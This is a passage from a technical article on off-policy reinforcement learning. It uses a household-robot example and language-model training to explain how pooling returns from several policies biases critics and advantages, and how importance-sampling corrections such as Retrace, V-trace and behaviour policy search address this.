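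| Variance of the mean, random sources | σ_O² + (1 − q)Δ² < σ_T²(2 + n_O/n_T) | 4.5, 5.25 | 0.0048, 0.0023 |
| Mean squared error for the target's value, fixed numbers | σ_O² + n_OΔ² < σ_T²(2 + n_O/n_T) | 4.5, 401.25 | 0.0048, 0.0642 |

When both sources contribute the same fixed number of returns, pooling raises the variance of the mean only if the other source's returns have more than three times the variance of the target's. Importance weights can create differences this large. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which discarding one of two sources reduces the variance of a weighted estimate from 64.27 to 4.27.

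When pooling lowers the variance of the mean but not its mean squared error, the estimate is precise but biased. This happens in both examples with fixed numbers. With unlimited expert returns, pooling would lower the mean squared error only if Δ² were less than σ_T²/n_T, that is, if the gap between the two values were smaller than the standard error of the planner's own average. With 50 planner returns, that standard error is about 2.1 steps, and the actual gap is 40 steps.

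## How pooled returns disturb a learned value function

A critic trains on small batches of recorded returns, and each batch moves its predictions part of the way towards that batch's returns. With pooled data, these returns are noisier, and their average shifts whenever the mix of episodes changes. The network may also learn to recognise which policy was acting. Any advantage computed from a pooled value contains an offset that depends on which policy produced the episode, not on how good the action was.

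### Noisier training targets

For one return G from state s, the squared error is [V(s) − G]², and its gradient with respect to the network's parameters is

2[V(s) − G] ∇V(s).

At a given state, G is the only random quantity in this expression, so the gradient's variance is proportional to the variance of the return. In the evenly divided household log, the return's variance at the starting state is 525, but it would be 125 if the experts and the planner had the same value there. The gap between their values acts like random errors in the training labels, so the critic needs 525/125 = 4.2 times as many randomly drawn returns to estimate the pooled value with the same precision.

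Pooling returns from sources with different values makes the running estimate V ← V + η[G − V] fluctuate more during training. With a constant learning rate η, the estimate never settles, and its variance levels off at η/(2 − η) times the variance of the returns. With η = 0.1, its standard deviation around −40 is 5.3 steps, compared with 2.6 steps if the sources had equal values. Lowering η to 0.025 reduces the standard deviation to 2.6 steps, but each return then moves the estimate only a quarter as far.

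Fixing each source's share of every batch helps for the same reason as fixing it in the whole log. For a batch of 64 returns from s, it lowers the variance of the batch average from 8.2 to 2.0. Using more steps from the same episode helps much less. A planner run of 60 steps supplies 60 training targets, but the planner produced them all, so their errors tend to have the same sign.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem in language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses a critic to compute advantages and limits how far each update can change the policy. A single policy generated all the data, so the results concern noisy return targets in general, not pooling. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, which gave every position in a response the same training target.

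To measure the true values, Li and colleagues had the model complete each partial solution 128 to 256 times and recorded how often it succeeded. The success rate often changed sharply from one position to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed almost level. They call this *value flattening*. It also appeared in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes, and worsened as the grid grew.

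Part of their explanation is an identity. If v_t is the prediction at position t, v̄ is the average prediction over a response of T positions, and R is the final reward, then

(1/T) Σ_t (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ_t (v_t − v̄)².

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalises predictions that differ between positions. With a table of values and unlimited data, the true values would still minimise the expected loss, because the average reward from each state equals its true value. Flattening must therefore depend on limited data and on how the network generalises. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring positions, which share nearly all their text, produce very similar gradients, so training on all of them mostly repeats the same update.

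To reduce this flattening, Li and colleagues trained the critic at only three positions in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and added one near the end of long responses. This reduced the critic's squared error at the three positions by 36%, 11% and 21%. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 48.5% to 50.5% for one with 8 billion. The smaller model scored only 36.6% with three randomly placed positions, so the spacing mattered as well as the number. In a pooled log, the policy that generated an episode also shifts all of its targets together, which might make flattening worse, but Li and colleagues did not test mixed data.

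### A target that moves with the mix

Suppose the developers add 150 planner episodes to their log of 50 expert and 50 planner episodes. The experts' share falls from 50% to 20%, and the pooled value at the starting state becomes

0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × (−60) = −52.

The pooled value was −40 before the mix changed and is now −52. Until the critic adjusts, its prediction is too high even as an estimate of the pooled value. With η = 0.1, the running estimate needs about 24 returns from the new mix to come within one step of −52 on average. With η = 0.025, it needs about 98, so the lower learning rate that reduces noise also makes this error last longer.

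Advantages change even if the developers refit the critic perfectly. A planner episode that finished in 50 steps was 10 steps worse than the old pooled value but is 2 steps better than the new one. A training method that reinforces actions with positive advantages would first discourage that episode's actions and later encourage them.

The mix of policies in a replay buffer changes continually. In advantage-weighted regression, Peng and colleagues add episodes from the latest policy at every iteration, discard the oldest ones once the buffer is full, and refit the critic to the whole buffer. Their partly bootstrapped targets use the previous iteration's critic, so an earlier mix can still influence the new predictions. These predictions probably drift gradually, since consecutive policies resemble each other. Suddenly adding or removing expert demonstrations would cause a larger jump.

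### Features that reveal the source

A network's input can include features that don't matter to the task. Suppose the experts usually switch on the kitchen light before they start, because they steer the robot through its camera. The light is on in 90% of expert episodes and 10% of planner episodes, and it has no effect on the dishes. In the evenly divided log, the average return is −24 with the light on and −56 with it off. Using the light reduces the critic's expected squared error from 525 to 269, so training favours predictions that depend on it.

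This can help because the light partly separates the sources, even if nobody recorded which source produced each episode. In a planner episode with the light off, the prediction of −56 is 4 steps from the planner's value, while the pooled value is 20 steps away.

The critic's prediction misleads when the light no longer indicates who is in control. In a home where the light is always on, the critic predicts −24, but the planner needs 60 steps. The error can also affect what the planner learns. Many methods score an action by its reward plus the change in the critic's prediction. Switching on the light takes one step and raises the prediction from −56 to −24, so it appears to save 31 steps overall.

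Features that do matter to the task can also reveal the source, as with the toppled stack of plates, which appears mostly in planner episodes. If it appears 10 steps after the start, the experts need 10 more steps from there and the planner needs 50, so neither has lost any time compared with its own average. But the pooled value falls from −40 to −46, when 10 steps of progress should have raised it to −30. The apparent loss of 16 steps comes entirely from the evidence that the planner is probably in control.

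In language-model training, a solution's style might reveal which model wrote it. A critic trained on solutions from a strong and a weak model could learn to predict success whenever a solution reads like the strong model's. That prediction would be reasonable as long as the strong model is the one writing that way, but the weak model may copy the style before it acquires the skill. Yan and colleagues saw something similar in a method without a critic. Early in training, the model's responses grew towards the length of the expert solutions while its rewards temporarily fell.

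The experiments on value flattening offer indirect evidence that critics learn such features. During ordinary PPO training, the critic became better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, while its predictions varied less within each response. This suggests that it relied increasingly on traits that stay the same throughout a response. Problem difficulty is one such trait. The policy that generated the response would be another when the data comes from several policies, but these experiments used only one, so it could not have contributed to the result.

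### The source offset in every advantage

The split behind the law of total variance also applies to advantages. If source i produced the return G, the advantage computed from the pooled value is

G − Vbar(s) = [G − V_i(s)] + [V_i(s) − Vbar(s)].

The first bracket compares the episode's return with what the same source usually achieves from s, and contains both the effect of the actions and luck. The second bracket is the *source offset*. In the evenly divided log, it is +20 for every expert episode and −20 for every planner episode.

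Suppose an expert takes a needless detour and finishes in 24 steps. This is 4 steps worse than the experts' average, but the pooled advantage is +16. If the planner finds a better grasp and finishes in 50 steps, it beats its own average by 10 steps, but the pooled advantage is −10. With this critic, the expert's detour gets a higher advantage than the planner's better grasp.

How much harm this does depends on how a training method uses the advantage. A *policy gradient* method changes the probability of each recorded action in proportion to its advantage, using the gradient ∇log π(a|s). If π itself chose the actions, adding any amount b(s) that depends only on the state leaves the expected update unchanged, because

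Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = 0.

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the last gradient is zero. When the planner learns from its own episodes, the offset of −20 therefore causes no systematic error, but it adds noise, since the average squared advantage at s rises from 225 to 625. Li and colleagues point out that errors in the baseline can alter the update from a finite batch. These errors can also alter PPO's later updates on the same batch, because PPO limits updates differently depending on the sign of the advantage.

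The offset of +20 no longer averages out when the planner learns from expert episodes without importance weights, because the experts chose those actions with their own probabilities. The offset then pushes the planner towards whatever the experts did, including the detour. The offsets of +20 and −20 cancel only for actions that both sources take equally often.

Advantage-weighted regression exponentiates the offset. With β = 20, this multiplies the weight of every expert action from s by about 2.7 and the weight of every planner action by about 0.37. The pooled value is still the correct baseline for that method's objective, but it becomes a problem if the developers use the weights to judge how well each source acted.

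### Group averages in language-model training

Many language-model developers avoid training a critic by using GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. As *CoRPO* (2025) notes, this average estimates the policy's expected reward, so it is a Monte-Carlo estimate of the problem's value. The original version of GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

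Suppose a model makes seven attempts and one succeeds. Adding one successful expert solution changes the numbers as follows.

| Quantity | 7 own attempts | With 1 expert solution |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| Advantage of the model's own success | 0.857 | 0.75 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| Advantage of each failure | −0.143 | −0.25 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | −0.41 | −0.58 |

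The model's success is as good as before, but it receives less credit, and each failure receives a larger penalty. In the split above, the model's own attempts each have an offset of 0.143 − 0.25 = −0.107.

Yan and colleagues use the same seven-to-one mix in their method, LUFFY. They trained on about 45,000 mathematics problems and removed expert solutions with wrong answers. Their formula divides by the standard deviation, but their experiments did not, so the undivided figures in the table apply to those experiments. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes the version with the division, and *RL-PLUS* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also standardises rewards over the model's own and external solutions together.

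Every retained expert solution is correct, so its reward always equals the expert's average of 1 and its whole advantage is source offset. If a fraction p of the model's seven attempts succeed, this offset is 7(1 − p)/8, which is 0.875 when they all fail and zero when they all succeed. Yan and colleagues intended the model to imitate the expert more strongly on problems it cannot solve and to rely on its own attempts once it can. Without the expert solution, seven failures would all have zero advantage, and the model would learn nothing from them.

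Yan and colleagues reported that LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for training on the model's own attempts alone, 44.1 for supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the expert solutions, and 48.2 for fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. On a hard set of problems, the rewards of the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero when it trained only on its own attempts but improved steadily with LUFFY.

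Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that two software bugs had weakened the fine-tuning results in this and several similar comparisons. With the bugs corrected, fine-tuning scored 52.2 alone and 57.0 when followed by reinforcement learning. Their single reproduction of LUFFY scored 46.3, less than one point above the original figure for learning from the model's own attempts.

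The correction removes the evidence that mixing groups is better than imitation learning followed by reinforcement learning. It provides little evidence about the effect of the shared average, because the compared methods differ in many other ways. Limozin and colleagues also leave open whether mixed groups would help a model that has already been properly fine-tuned.

Mixing attempts from different models without correction can clearly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on each other's attempts as well as their own. Without correction, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.635 before training to 0.583. With their corrections, it rose to 0.755. Its stronger partner, an instruction-tuned version of the same model, fell from 0.789 to 0.691 without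 correction and rose to 0.818 with the corrections.

The corrections combined four changes, including importance weights and tighter limits on updates, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the baseline. The offset would have favoured the stronger model's answers, but both models became worse, so it is unlikely to explain all of the damage.

The corrected baseline multiplies the other model's rewards by the ratio of the two models' average rewards. If one model averages 0.4 and its partner 0.8, the partner's rewards are halved in the first model's baseline. Zhang and colleagues recalculate the ratio at every training step, so it follows changes in the models' abilities. But the correction removes the offset only on average. On a problem that both models solve 80% of the time, the first model's baseline would be (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, which is 0.2 too low.

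### When the offset is useful information

Zhu and colleagues group a search model's attempts by features such as the number of searches, and they regard the offset as a bias to remove. They argue that a shared baseline penalises every attempt in a low-scoring group, which discourages the model from exploring strategies that might work well with more practice. Their base model settled at about one search per question with a shared baseline, but reached about 2.5 with their method, which relies mainly on a separate baseline for each group. Its average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 33.3 to 41.6. They suggest that a PPO critic that does not account for the group may cause a similar bias.

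However, the number of searches is the model's own choice. If p_k is the probability of group k and μ_k is its average reward, the expected reward is Σ_k p_k μ_k, and its gradient is

Σ_k p_k ∇μ_k + Σ_k μ_k ∇p_k.

The second sum makes the better groups more likely, and separate baselines remove that sum. Zhu and colleagues prove that their fully separated version follows only a weighted combination of the gradients ∇μ_k. Their final method adds back some of the shared-baseline advantage, which raised the base model's average from 36.7 to 41.6. They explain the gain by the noisy averages of small groups, but useful information in the offset could also explain it.

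Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026) tested both possibilities in *One Offset, Two Directions*. A language model proposed four strategies for each mathematics problem, then made eight attempts with each strategy. For Qwen3-8B-Base, removing 30% of the strategy's offset from the advantages raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 1.3 percentage points on average, while increasing the offset by 30% raised it by 3.8 points. The corresponding gains for a second model were 1.4 and 2.6 points. The effects on average accuracy were small, between −0.2 and +1.0 points.

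When Zhou and colleagues assigned the offsets to the wrong strategies, both versions performed worse than an unadjusted baseline, so the gains depended on matching each offset to its strategy. A larger increase also hurt performance, and at 70% the first model solved fewer problems than with no adjustment. An offset estimated from eight attempts has a standard error of up to 0.18, and a large multiplier amplifies that error along with the information.

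A single policy can choose between these groups because they are strategies, but the planner cannot choose to be an expert. The +20 offset is useful to the planner only as far as it can copy what makes the experts faster. Imitation may help if the experts are faster because they choose better which dish to move first. But if they are faster because they are dexterous enough to correct a slipping grip, the planner might copy their risky grasp without being able to make the correction.

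### Distinguishing noise, drift and offset

Noise, drift and offset can all leave a critic with large errors, but they need different remedies. Averaging the error G − V(s) separately for each source helps to tell them apart. With noise alone, both averages approach zero as returns accumulate. With a source offset, the experts' average stays near +20 and the planner's near −20. With 50 returns from each, the standard errors are 0.7 and 2.1 steps, so the offset would be easy to detect. Drift appears in the average over all sources, which would be about −12 just after the experts' share falls to 20% and would return to zero as the critic adapts.

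Larger batches and lower learning rates reduce noise but don't remove the offset, and a lower learning rate makes the critic slower to follow drift. Drawing half of every batch from each source would keep the pooled value at the starting state at −40, however many planner episodes the developers add. At later states, the mix could still change if the planner's behaviour changed. Even with a stable target and little noise, a planner episode that finishes in 50 steps would have an advantage of −10. Its advantage relative to the planner's usual performance is +10, but to calculate that, the developers need an estimate of the planner's own value.

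## Reweighting returns towards one policy

The developers can use importance weights to estimate the planner's value from both the experts' episodes and the planner's own. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

### The weight for a whole return

Let π be the target policy and b the behaviour policy. The probability of an episode is a product with two factors per step, the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the reward and next state. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the two products. For an episode that runs from step t to step T, this leaves

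W = Π_{k=t}^{T−1} κ_k, with κ_k = π(A_k|S_k) / b(A_k|S_k).

Computing W therefore requires no model of how plates slip or cups tip over. The *ordinary importance sampling* estimate is the average of W × G over the recorded returns.

To see that it is unbiased, let P_π(h) and P_b(h) be the probabilities of an episode h under the two policies. Then

E_b[W G] = Σ_h P_b(h) [P_π(h)/P_b(h)] G(h) = Σ_h P_π(h) G(h) = V_π(s).

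The second step is valid only if b can produce every episode that π can. This *support condition* holds if, in each state, b has some chance of taking every action that π might take. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) requires slightly more, that the behaviour policy give every action in every state a positive probability.

If the condition fails, more data will not correct the estimate. In the earlier example, the planner needs 55 steps, or 105 in the one run out of ten when it gets stuck. If it gets stuck only by trying a grip that no expert uses, those runs never appear in the experts' episodes, and the estimate converges to 0.9 × (−55) = −49.5 instead of −60. The average weight should be 1 but would approach 0.9 here, which is a partial sign of the problem.

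### Self-normalised and per-decision weights

*Self-normalised* importance sampling, which Precup and colleagues call weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of returns:

V̂(s) = Σ_i W_i G_i / Σ_i W_i

An unusually large weight now appears in the denominator too, which limits its effect. If every return were −20, this estimate would be −20 whatever the weights, while the ordinary estimate would be −20 times the average weight.

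Self-normalising the weights biases the estimate. With a single return, the weight cancels, so the expected estimate is the behaviour policy's value. The bias disappears as the log grows, but can do so very slowly. A self-normalised estimate always lies between the lowest and highest returns in the log. The worst of 50 expert returns would typically be around −31, so no weights could bring the estimate down to the planner's −60.

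*Per-decision* importance sampling uses the fact that an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. It gives each reward only the ratios up to that point:

V̂(s) = average of Σ_{k=t}^{T−1} (κ_t κ_{t+1} … κ_k) R_{k+1}

The next ratio averages Σ_a b(a|s) π(a|s)/b(a|s) = 1 whatever has happened so far, so leaving out the later ratios does not change the estimate's expected value. Precup and colleagues proved that this estimate is unbiased and consistent, meaning it converges to the true value. They also gave a self-normalised version, which is consistent but biased.

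Per-decision weights help most when the rewards are spread over the episode. In one example, every episode lasts 10 steps with a reward of −1 per step, and the target policy picks the first of two actions with probability 0.8, while the behaviour policy picks it with probability 0.5. The weighted return has a variance of about 2,065 with whole-episode weights and 336 with per-decision weights. If the only reward is for success at the end, as in many robot tasks and most mathematics training for language models, the two methods give the same estimate.

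### Long episodes and effective sample size

In that example, the step ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the first action and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the second. Its mean is 1, and its mean square is

0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36.

If the policies make the same kind of choice at every step, the mean squares multiply, so the mean squared weight is 1.36¹⁰ ≈ 21.6 after 10 steps and 1.36²⁰ ≈ 469 after 20.

The *effective sample size* translates this into a number of episodes. If the weights were unrelated to the returns, n weighted returns with variance σ² would give a self-normalised estimate with a variance of about σ² E[W²]/n. An unweighted mean of m returns has a variance of σ²/m, so the two are equally precise when m = n/E[W²]. From a log, the usual estimate of m is

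(Σ_i W_i)² / Σ_i W_i².

By this measure, 1,000 episodes of 10 steps are worth about 46 on-policy episodes, and 1,000 episodes of 20 steps are worth about two. If the experts and the planner differed by this much at every step, reweighting the 50 expert episodes of about 20 steps would add the equivalent of roughly a tenth of an on-policy episode to the planner's 50.

The reason is that few episodes under the behaviour policy b look like the target policy's. In 20 steps, the target policy usually takes the first action 16 times or more. The behaviour policy does so in about 6 of every 1,000 episodes, and together those 6 carry 63% of the total weight on average. A typical episode under b, with ten actions of each kind, has a weight of 0.01.

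The effective sample size calculated from a log can be much too high. Almost 90% of the mean squared weight comes from episodes with at least 18 first actions, which occur about once in 5,000 episodes. A log of 1,000 episodes would probably contain none of these, so the calculation would leave out the largest weights.

The growth is much faster when the policies disagree more. Precup and colleagues compared their estimators on 100 randomly generated environments with the same 80–20 target policy, using both a 50–50 behaviour policy and a 20–80 one that usually took the other action. With the 20–80 policy, the mean squared ratio is 3.25 per step, or about 131,000 over 10 steps.

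### Clipped weights

Large weights come from multiplying many ratios above 1. Methods that *clip* the weights cap each ratio and rely on a critic for whatever the clipped weights leave out. The value the estimate converges to depends on which ratios they cap.

Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, introduced Retrace, which learns action values. It starts from the critic's present estimate Q(S_t, A_t) and adds a series of corrections, one for each later step:

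Σ_{k≥t} γ^{k−t} (c_{t+1} … c_k) [R_{k+1} + γ Σ_a π(a|S_{k+1}) Q(S_{k+1}, a) − Q(S_k, A_k)]

Each bracket is a TD error, the difference between the critic's estimate for one step and an estimate made one step later with more information. The factors c_j, called *traces*, determine how much of a later error reaches an earlier estimate. Retrace sets c_j = λ min(1, κ_j), where λ between 0 and 1 is an optional extra discount. No trace exceeds 1, so their product can't grow.

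Clipping the traces does not bias the values that the updates converge to. Given the action A_k, its bracket depends only on the environment and on the target policy's choice of next action. If Q already equals the target policy's action values, every bracket therefore averages to zero, whichever policy chose A_k and whatever the traces are. Munos and colleagues proved that repeated updates converge to the target policy's action values for any pair of behaviour and target policies, and noted that the result extends to a sequence of behaviour policies. For pooled logs, the limit therefore does not depend on each source's share of the data.

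Until the critic converges, its errors bias the updates. In the two-action example with λ = 1, the clipped ratios are 1 and 0.4, so the trace shrinks by an average factor of 0.7 per step. After 10 steps, a TD error carries only about 3% of its full weight on average, and the update relies on the critic's estimates for the rest. With γ = 0.99, Munos and colleagues' bound guarantees that one expected update in a long episode reduces the critic's largest error by at least 3.3%. The guaranteed reduction is 1% for one-step TD learning and 100% for complete on-policy returns.

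*Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) confirms that capping each ratio at 1 removes the exponentially growing factor in the variance. But clipping each ratio separately can discard more than necessary. If the ratios are 0.4, 1.6 and 1.6, their exact product is 1.02, but Retrace clips them to 0.4, 1 and 1, which gives a product of only 0.4. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) identifies this loss, which later steps cannot reverse, and proves convergence for methods whose traces depend on the whole past. One of these methods clips the running product instead of each ratio.

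V-trace, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *IMPALA*, learns state values and clips in two places:

v_t = V(S_t) + Σ_{k≥t} γ^{k−t} (c_t … c_{k−1}) min(K, κ_k) [R_{k+1} + γV(S_{k+1}) − V(S_k)]

The traces are c_j = min(C, κ_j). The ceiling C on the traces affects only how quickly the estimates converge, as in Retrace. The ceiling K affects what they converge to. The TD error of a state value includes the effect of the action A_k, which the behaviour policy chose, so it averages zero under the target policy only with the full ratio κ_k. Espeholt and colleagues proved that with a ceiling K, V-trace converges to the value of the policy

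π_K(a|s) ∝ min(K b(a|s), π(a|s)).

For the 80–20 target and the 50–50 behaviour policy, K = 1 gives the two actions weights of 0.5 and 0.2, so V-trace evaluates a policy that picks the first action 71% of the time. With K = 1.6 or more, V-trace clips nothing in the TD errors, and its limit is the target policy's own value. The bias is larger when the policies disagree more. If the planner stacks the plates first 90% of the time and the experts do so 10% of the time, V-trace with K = 1 on expert data evaluates a policy that stacks first half the time.

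When a log has several sources, the limit again depends on the mix of sources. If half the visits to this state come from the planner and each update looks only one step ahead, the evaluated policy stacks first in 83% of cases. Adding expert episodes would lower that percentage.

Espeholt and colleagues needed the correction because many copies of an agent collected data using older versions of the policy being trained. They compared several corrections on five tasks in a simulated 3D world, drawing half of each batch from a replay buffer. The table gives the final return, averaged over the three best hyperparameter settings.

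| Task | V-trace | Weights in the policy update only | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 47.1 | 54.7 | 35.0 |
| Keys and doors | 35.8 | 34.4 | 21.1 |
| Laser tag | 34.5 | 26.4 | 2.8 |
| Finding goals | 250.8 | 204.8 | 85.0 |
| Collecting fruit | 46.9 | 41.6 | 11.2 |

The middle column leaves the critic's targets uncorrected, so comparing it with the first column shows what correcting the values adds. This correction helped on four of the five tasks, though only slightly on one. Of the ceilings 1, 10 and 100 for K, 1 worked best, so the reduction in variance outweighed the bias. However, the behaviour policies were recent versions of the same agent, so they would have differed from the target much less than human experts differ from a planner.

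### Who acted at each step

When the data come from several policies, the simplest rule is to divide by the action probabilities of the policy that generated the episode, as *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (2019) describes. Dividing by the average of all the policies' probabilities instead can lower the variance. Doubly robust estimators, which add a critic, can also lower it. The next section covers both methods.

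When control switches between policies within an episode, the rule has to apply step by step. In the earlier episode with a takeover after 30 steps, the planner's steps each have a ratio of 1, so only the expert's 12 steps add variance. Each expert step multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.36, which brings it to 40, compared with about 406,000 if an expert had controlled all 42 steps. If the log labelled the whole episode as the planner's, the episode would have a weight of 1 and the expert's fast finish would be counted as the planner's.

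Correct step ratios also keep the estimate unbiased when experts take over mostly because the planner is in trouble, provided that the decision to take over depends only on the past. At each step, given the past, the ratio reweights the actions of whoever is in control so that, on average, they match the planner's.

Two common practices invalidate this argument. First, an operator may block a risky grasp that the planner has begun. The log then contains only the planner's safer grasps, each with a ratio of 1, as though the planner never chose anything else. Second, the experts may always take over when the planner is stuck and never repeat its failed attempts. The support condition then fails, and weighting cannot restore the missing long runs.

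Software can record the necessary information with little overhead when every source is a program. In IMPALA, each copy of the agent sends its action probabilities to the learner along with the states, actions and rewards. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) stores the parameters of the action distribution with each state in the replay buffer, because the buffer holds data from several policies. The method uses these parameters to draw alternative actions during training, but the same record would be enough to calculate importance weights.

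### Unknown action probabilities

Human experts do not report the probabilities of their actions, such as a 70% chance of picking up the cup first. Asking them to repeat the choice would give a poor estimate of these probabilities, because they remember what they did last time. A planner that runs on a company's servers may return only its chosen action, without probabilities.

The developers can query such a planner repeatedly in the same state. If it chooses an action in 80 of 100 queries, the estimated probability is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.04. Rare actions are harder to estimate, because an action with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 queries. If an action's estimated probability under the target policy is zero, any episode containing that action gets a weight of zero.

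The developers can fit a model that predicts the experts' recorded actions from the states and use its probabilities in the denominator. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* recommends this when the behaviour policy is unknown. The fitted probabilities can even give a more accurate result than the true ones.

Suppose one action always gives a return of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the target policy picks the first with probability 0.8, so its value is 0.8. A behaviour policy that picks each action with equal probability happens to pick the first in 7 of 10 episodes. With the true probabilities, the estimate is 0.7 × 0.8/0.5 = 1.12. Replacing the 0.5 with the observed frequency gives 0.7 × 0.8/0.7 = 0.8, the true value. Using estimated probabilities corrects for the first action appearing too often by chance, but not for chance in the environment, such as an unusual number of slipping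 plates.

*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) studies reweighting with estimated action probabilities for episodes with many steps. It proves that the estimate is biased but consistent if the model can represent the true behaviour policy, and that in large samples its variance is at most that of the estimate with true probabilities. On a four-by-four grid, estimated probabilities reduced the error of ordinary, self-normalised and doubly robust estimates, but only when the model was fitted to the same episodes that it reweighted. When it was fitted to a separate set, the error was higher than with the true probabilities, because the action frequencies in one set don't correct for the sampling error in another.

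In tests on two simulated robots, with 400 episodes and neural networks as models, the method lowered the error on both, but one of the reductions could have been due to chance. On the robot Hopper, a smaller network had about 25% less evaluation error than the network that best predicted held-out actions.

With little data, the method can fail badly. If every state in the log is unique, as with camera images, a flexible model can assign each recorded action a probability of 1. The weight is then the product of the target probabilities alone. In the two-action example, the average weight after 10 steps is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, instead of 1, so a true value of −10 would be estimated as about −0.01. Hanna and colleagues saw a milder form of this when their estimates moved from too high to too low as their networks trained. They suggest using held-out data to limit overfitting. Models that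 also used earlier states and actions did better with plenty of data but worse with little.

Small errors also accumulate over long episodes. If the model underestimates the probability of every recorded action by 5%, the weight is 2.8 times too large after 20 steps and about 22 times too large after 60. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves a bound on the bias that grows exponentially with episode length, and gives an example in which the bias grows that fast.

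The older *tree backup* algorithm of Precup and colleagues avoids this problem. Its traces equal the target policy's probability for the recorded action, and it uses the critic's estimates for the actions not taken. The behaviour policy does not appear in the formula, so it may be unknown, change over time or depend on things outside the recorded state, which makes the method well suited to data from human experts. But it shortens the returns even when no correction is necessary. On the 80–20 policy's own data, the average trace would be 0.68 per step and only 2% of a TD error would remain after 10 steps, while Retrace with λ = 1 would keep all of it.

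### Behaviour policies that reduce variance

In all these examples, reweighting makes the returns noisier than on-policy data. Behaviour policy search uses the same weights to make them less noisy.

Suppose the planner faces one decision. With probability 0.8 it takes an action that leads to a return of −10, and with probability 0.2 one that leads to −60. The planner's value is −20, and the variance of its own returns is 400. If the robot instead chooses the actions with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the weighted returns are (0.8/0.4) × (−10) = −20 and (0.2/0.6) × (−60) = −20, so a single episode gives the exact value. The robot's probability for each action is proportional to the planner's probability times the size of the return. This takes more robot time, because the average episode is now 40 steps instead of 20.

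*Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (2017) was the first to propose searching for a behaviour policy that reduces the variance of the estimate in reinforcement learning. It shows that a behaviour policy giving a zero-variance estimate exists whenever all returns are positive and the environment is deterministic. However, finding that policy requires knowing the returns that one is trying to estimate.

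Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Behaviour Policy Optimization*, use a version that an agent can learn while it trains. Building on earlier work by Liu and Zhang, they set

b(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) √q̂(s, a),

where q̂(s, a) is the expected square of the return after action a if the target policy acts from then on. It is large for actions whose outcomes are extreme or unpredictable, so the robot tries those actions more often. A second critic can learn q̂ with ordinary TD methods by using a modified reward and the discount γ².

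The weighted returns from b provably have no higher variance than the target policy's own returns. The reduction is at least the variance of √q̂(s, a) over the target policy's actions, which is zero only if q̂ is the same for all of them. In the example above, √q̂ is 10 or 60, its variance is 400, and the weighting removes all the variance in the returns. The proof assumes exact values, complete returns and unclipped weights.

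In their experiments, Goodall and colleagues added this behaviour policy to PPO and trained simulated robots. They clipped the weights, unlike in the proof. The table gives the return after training, averaged over 10 runs, with standard errors, for ordinary PPO and for two of the four clipping schemes they tried.

| Robot | PPO | Ceilings C = 1 and K = 1.5 | Ceiling of 1 on the whole product |
|---|---|---|---|
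| Ant | 1106 ± 111 | 1690 ± 125 | 1400 ± 122 |
| HalfCheetah, state-dependent exploration | 3425 ± 468 | 3431 ± 431 | 3477 ± 356 |
| HalfCheetah, standard settings | 3527 ± 670 | 4749 ± 419 | 3656 ± 588 |
| Hopper | 2126 ± 492 | 2316 ± 326 | 2770 ± 296 |
| Walker2d | 2091 ± 408 | 2898 ± 513 | 3044 ± 332 |

Across all four schemes, 19 of the 20 average returns were higher than PPO's. Many of the differences are small compared with their standard errors, and no scheme was best everywhere. These returns measure how well the robots learned, so they support the variance result only indirectly. The theorem is stronger evidence that on-policy data are not always the least noisy.

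Chen and colleagues warn that a behaviour policy designed in a simulator may still give high variance in the real world, where actions have different effects. They therefore train the policy against an adversary that alters the simulator's transitions to make the variance as large as possible. They found that this method was less sensitive to such changes than earlier ones.

For the household robot, this approach could guide the collection of new episodes but could not improve the existing log. The expert episodes in that log contain few failed grasps or long detours, which a designed policy would sample more often.

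## Weighting against the whole mixture

When a log has several sources, the denominator of an importance weight can be either the probability under the source that acted or the average probability under all the sources. For a single decision, the two choices are

per-source weight = π(a|s) / π_i(a|s)

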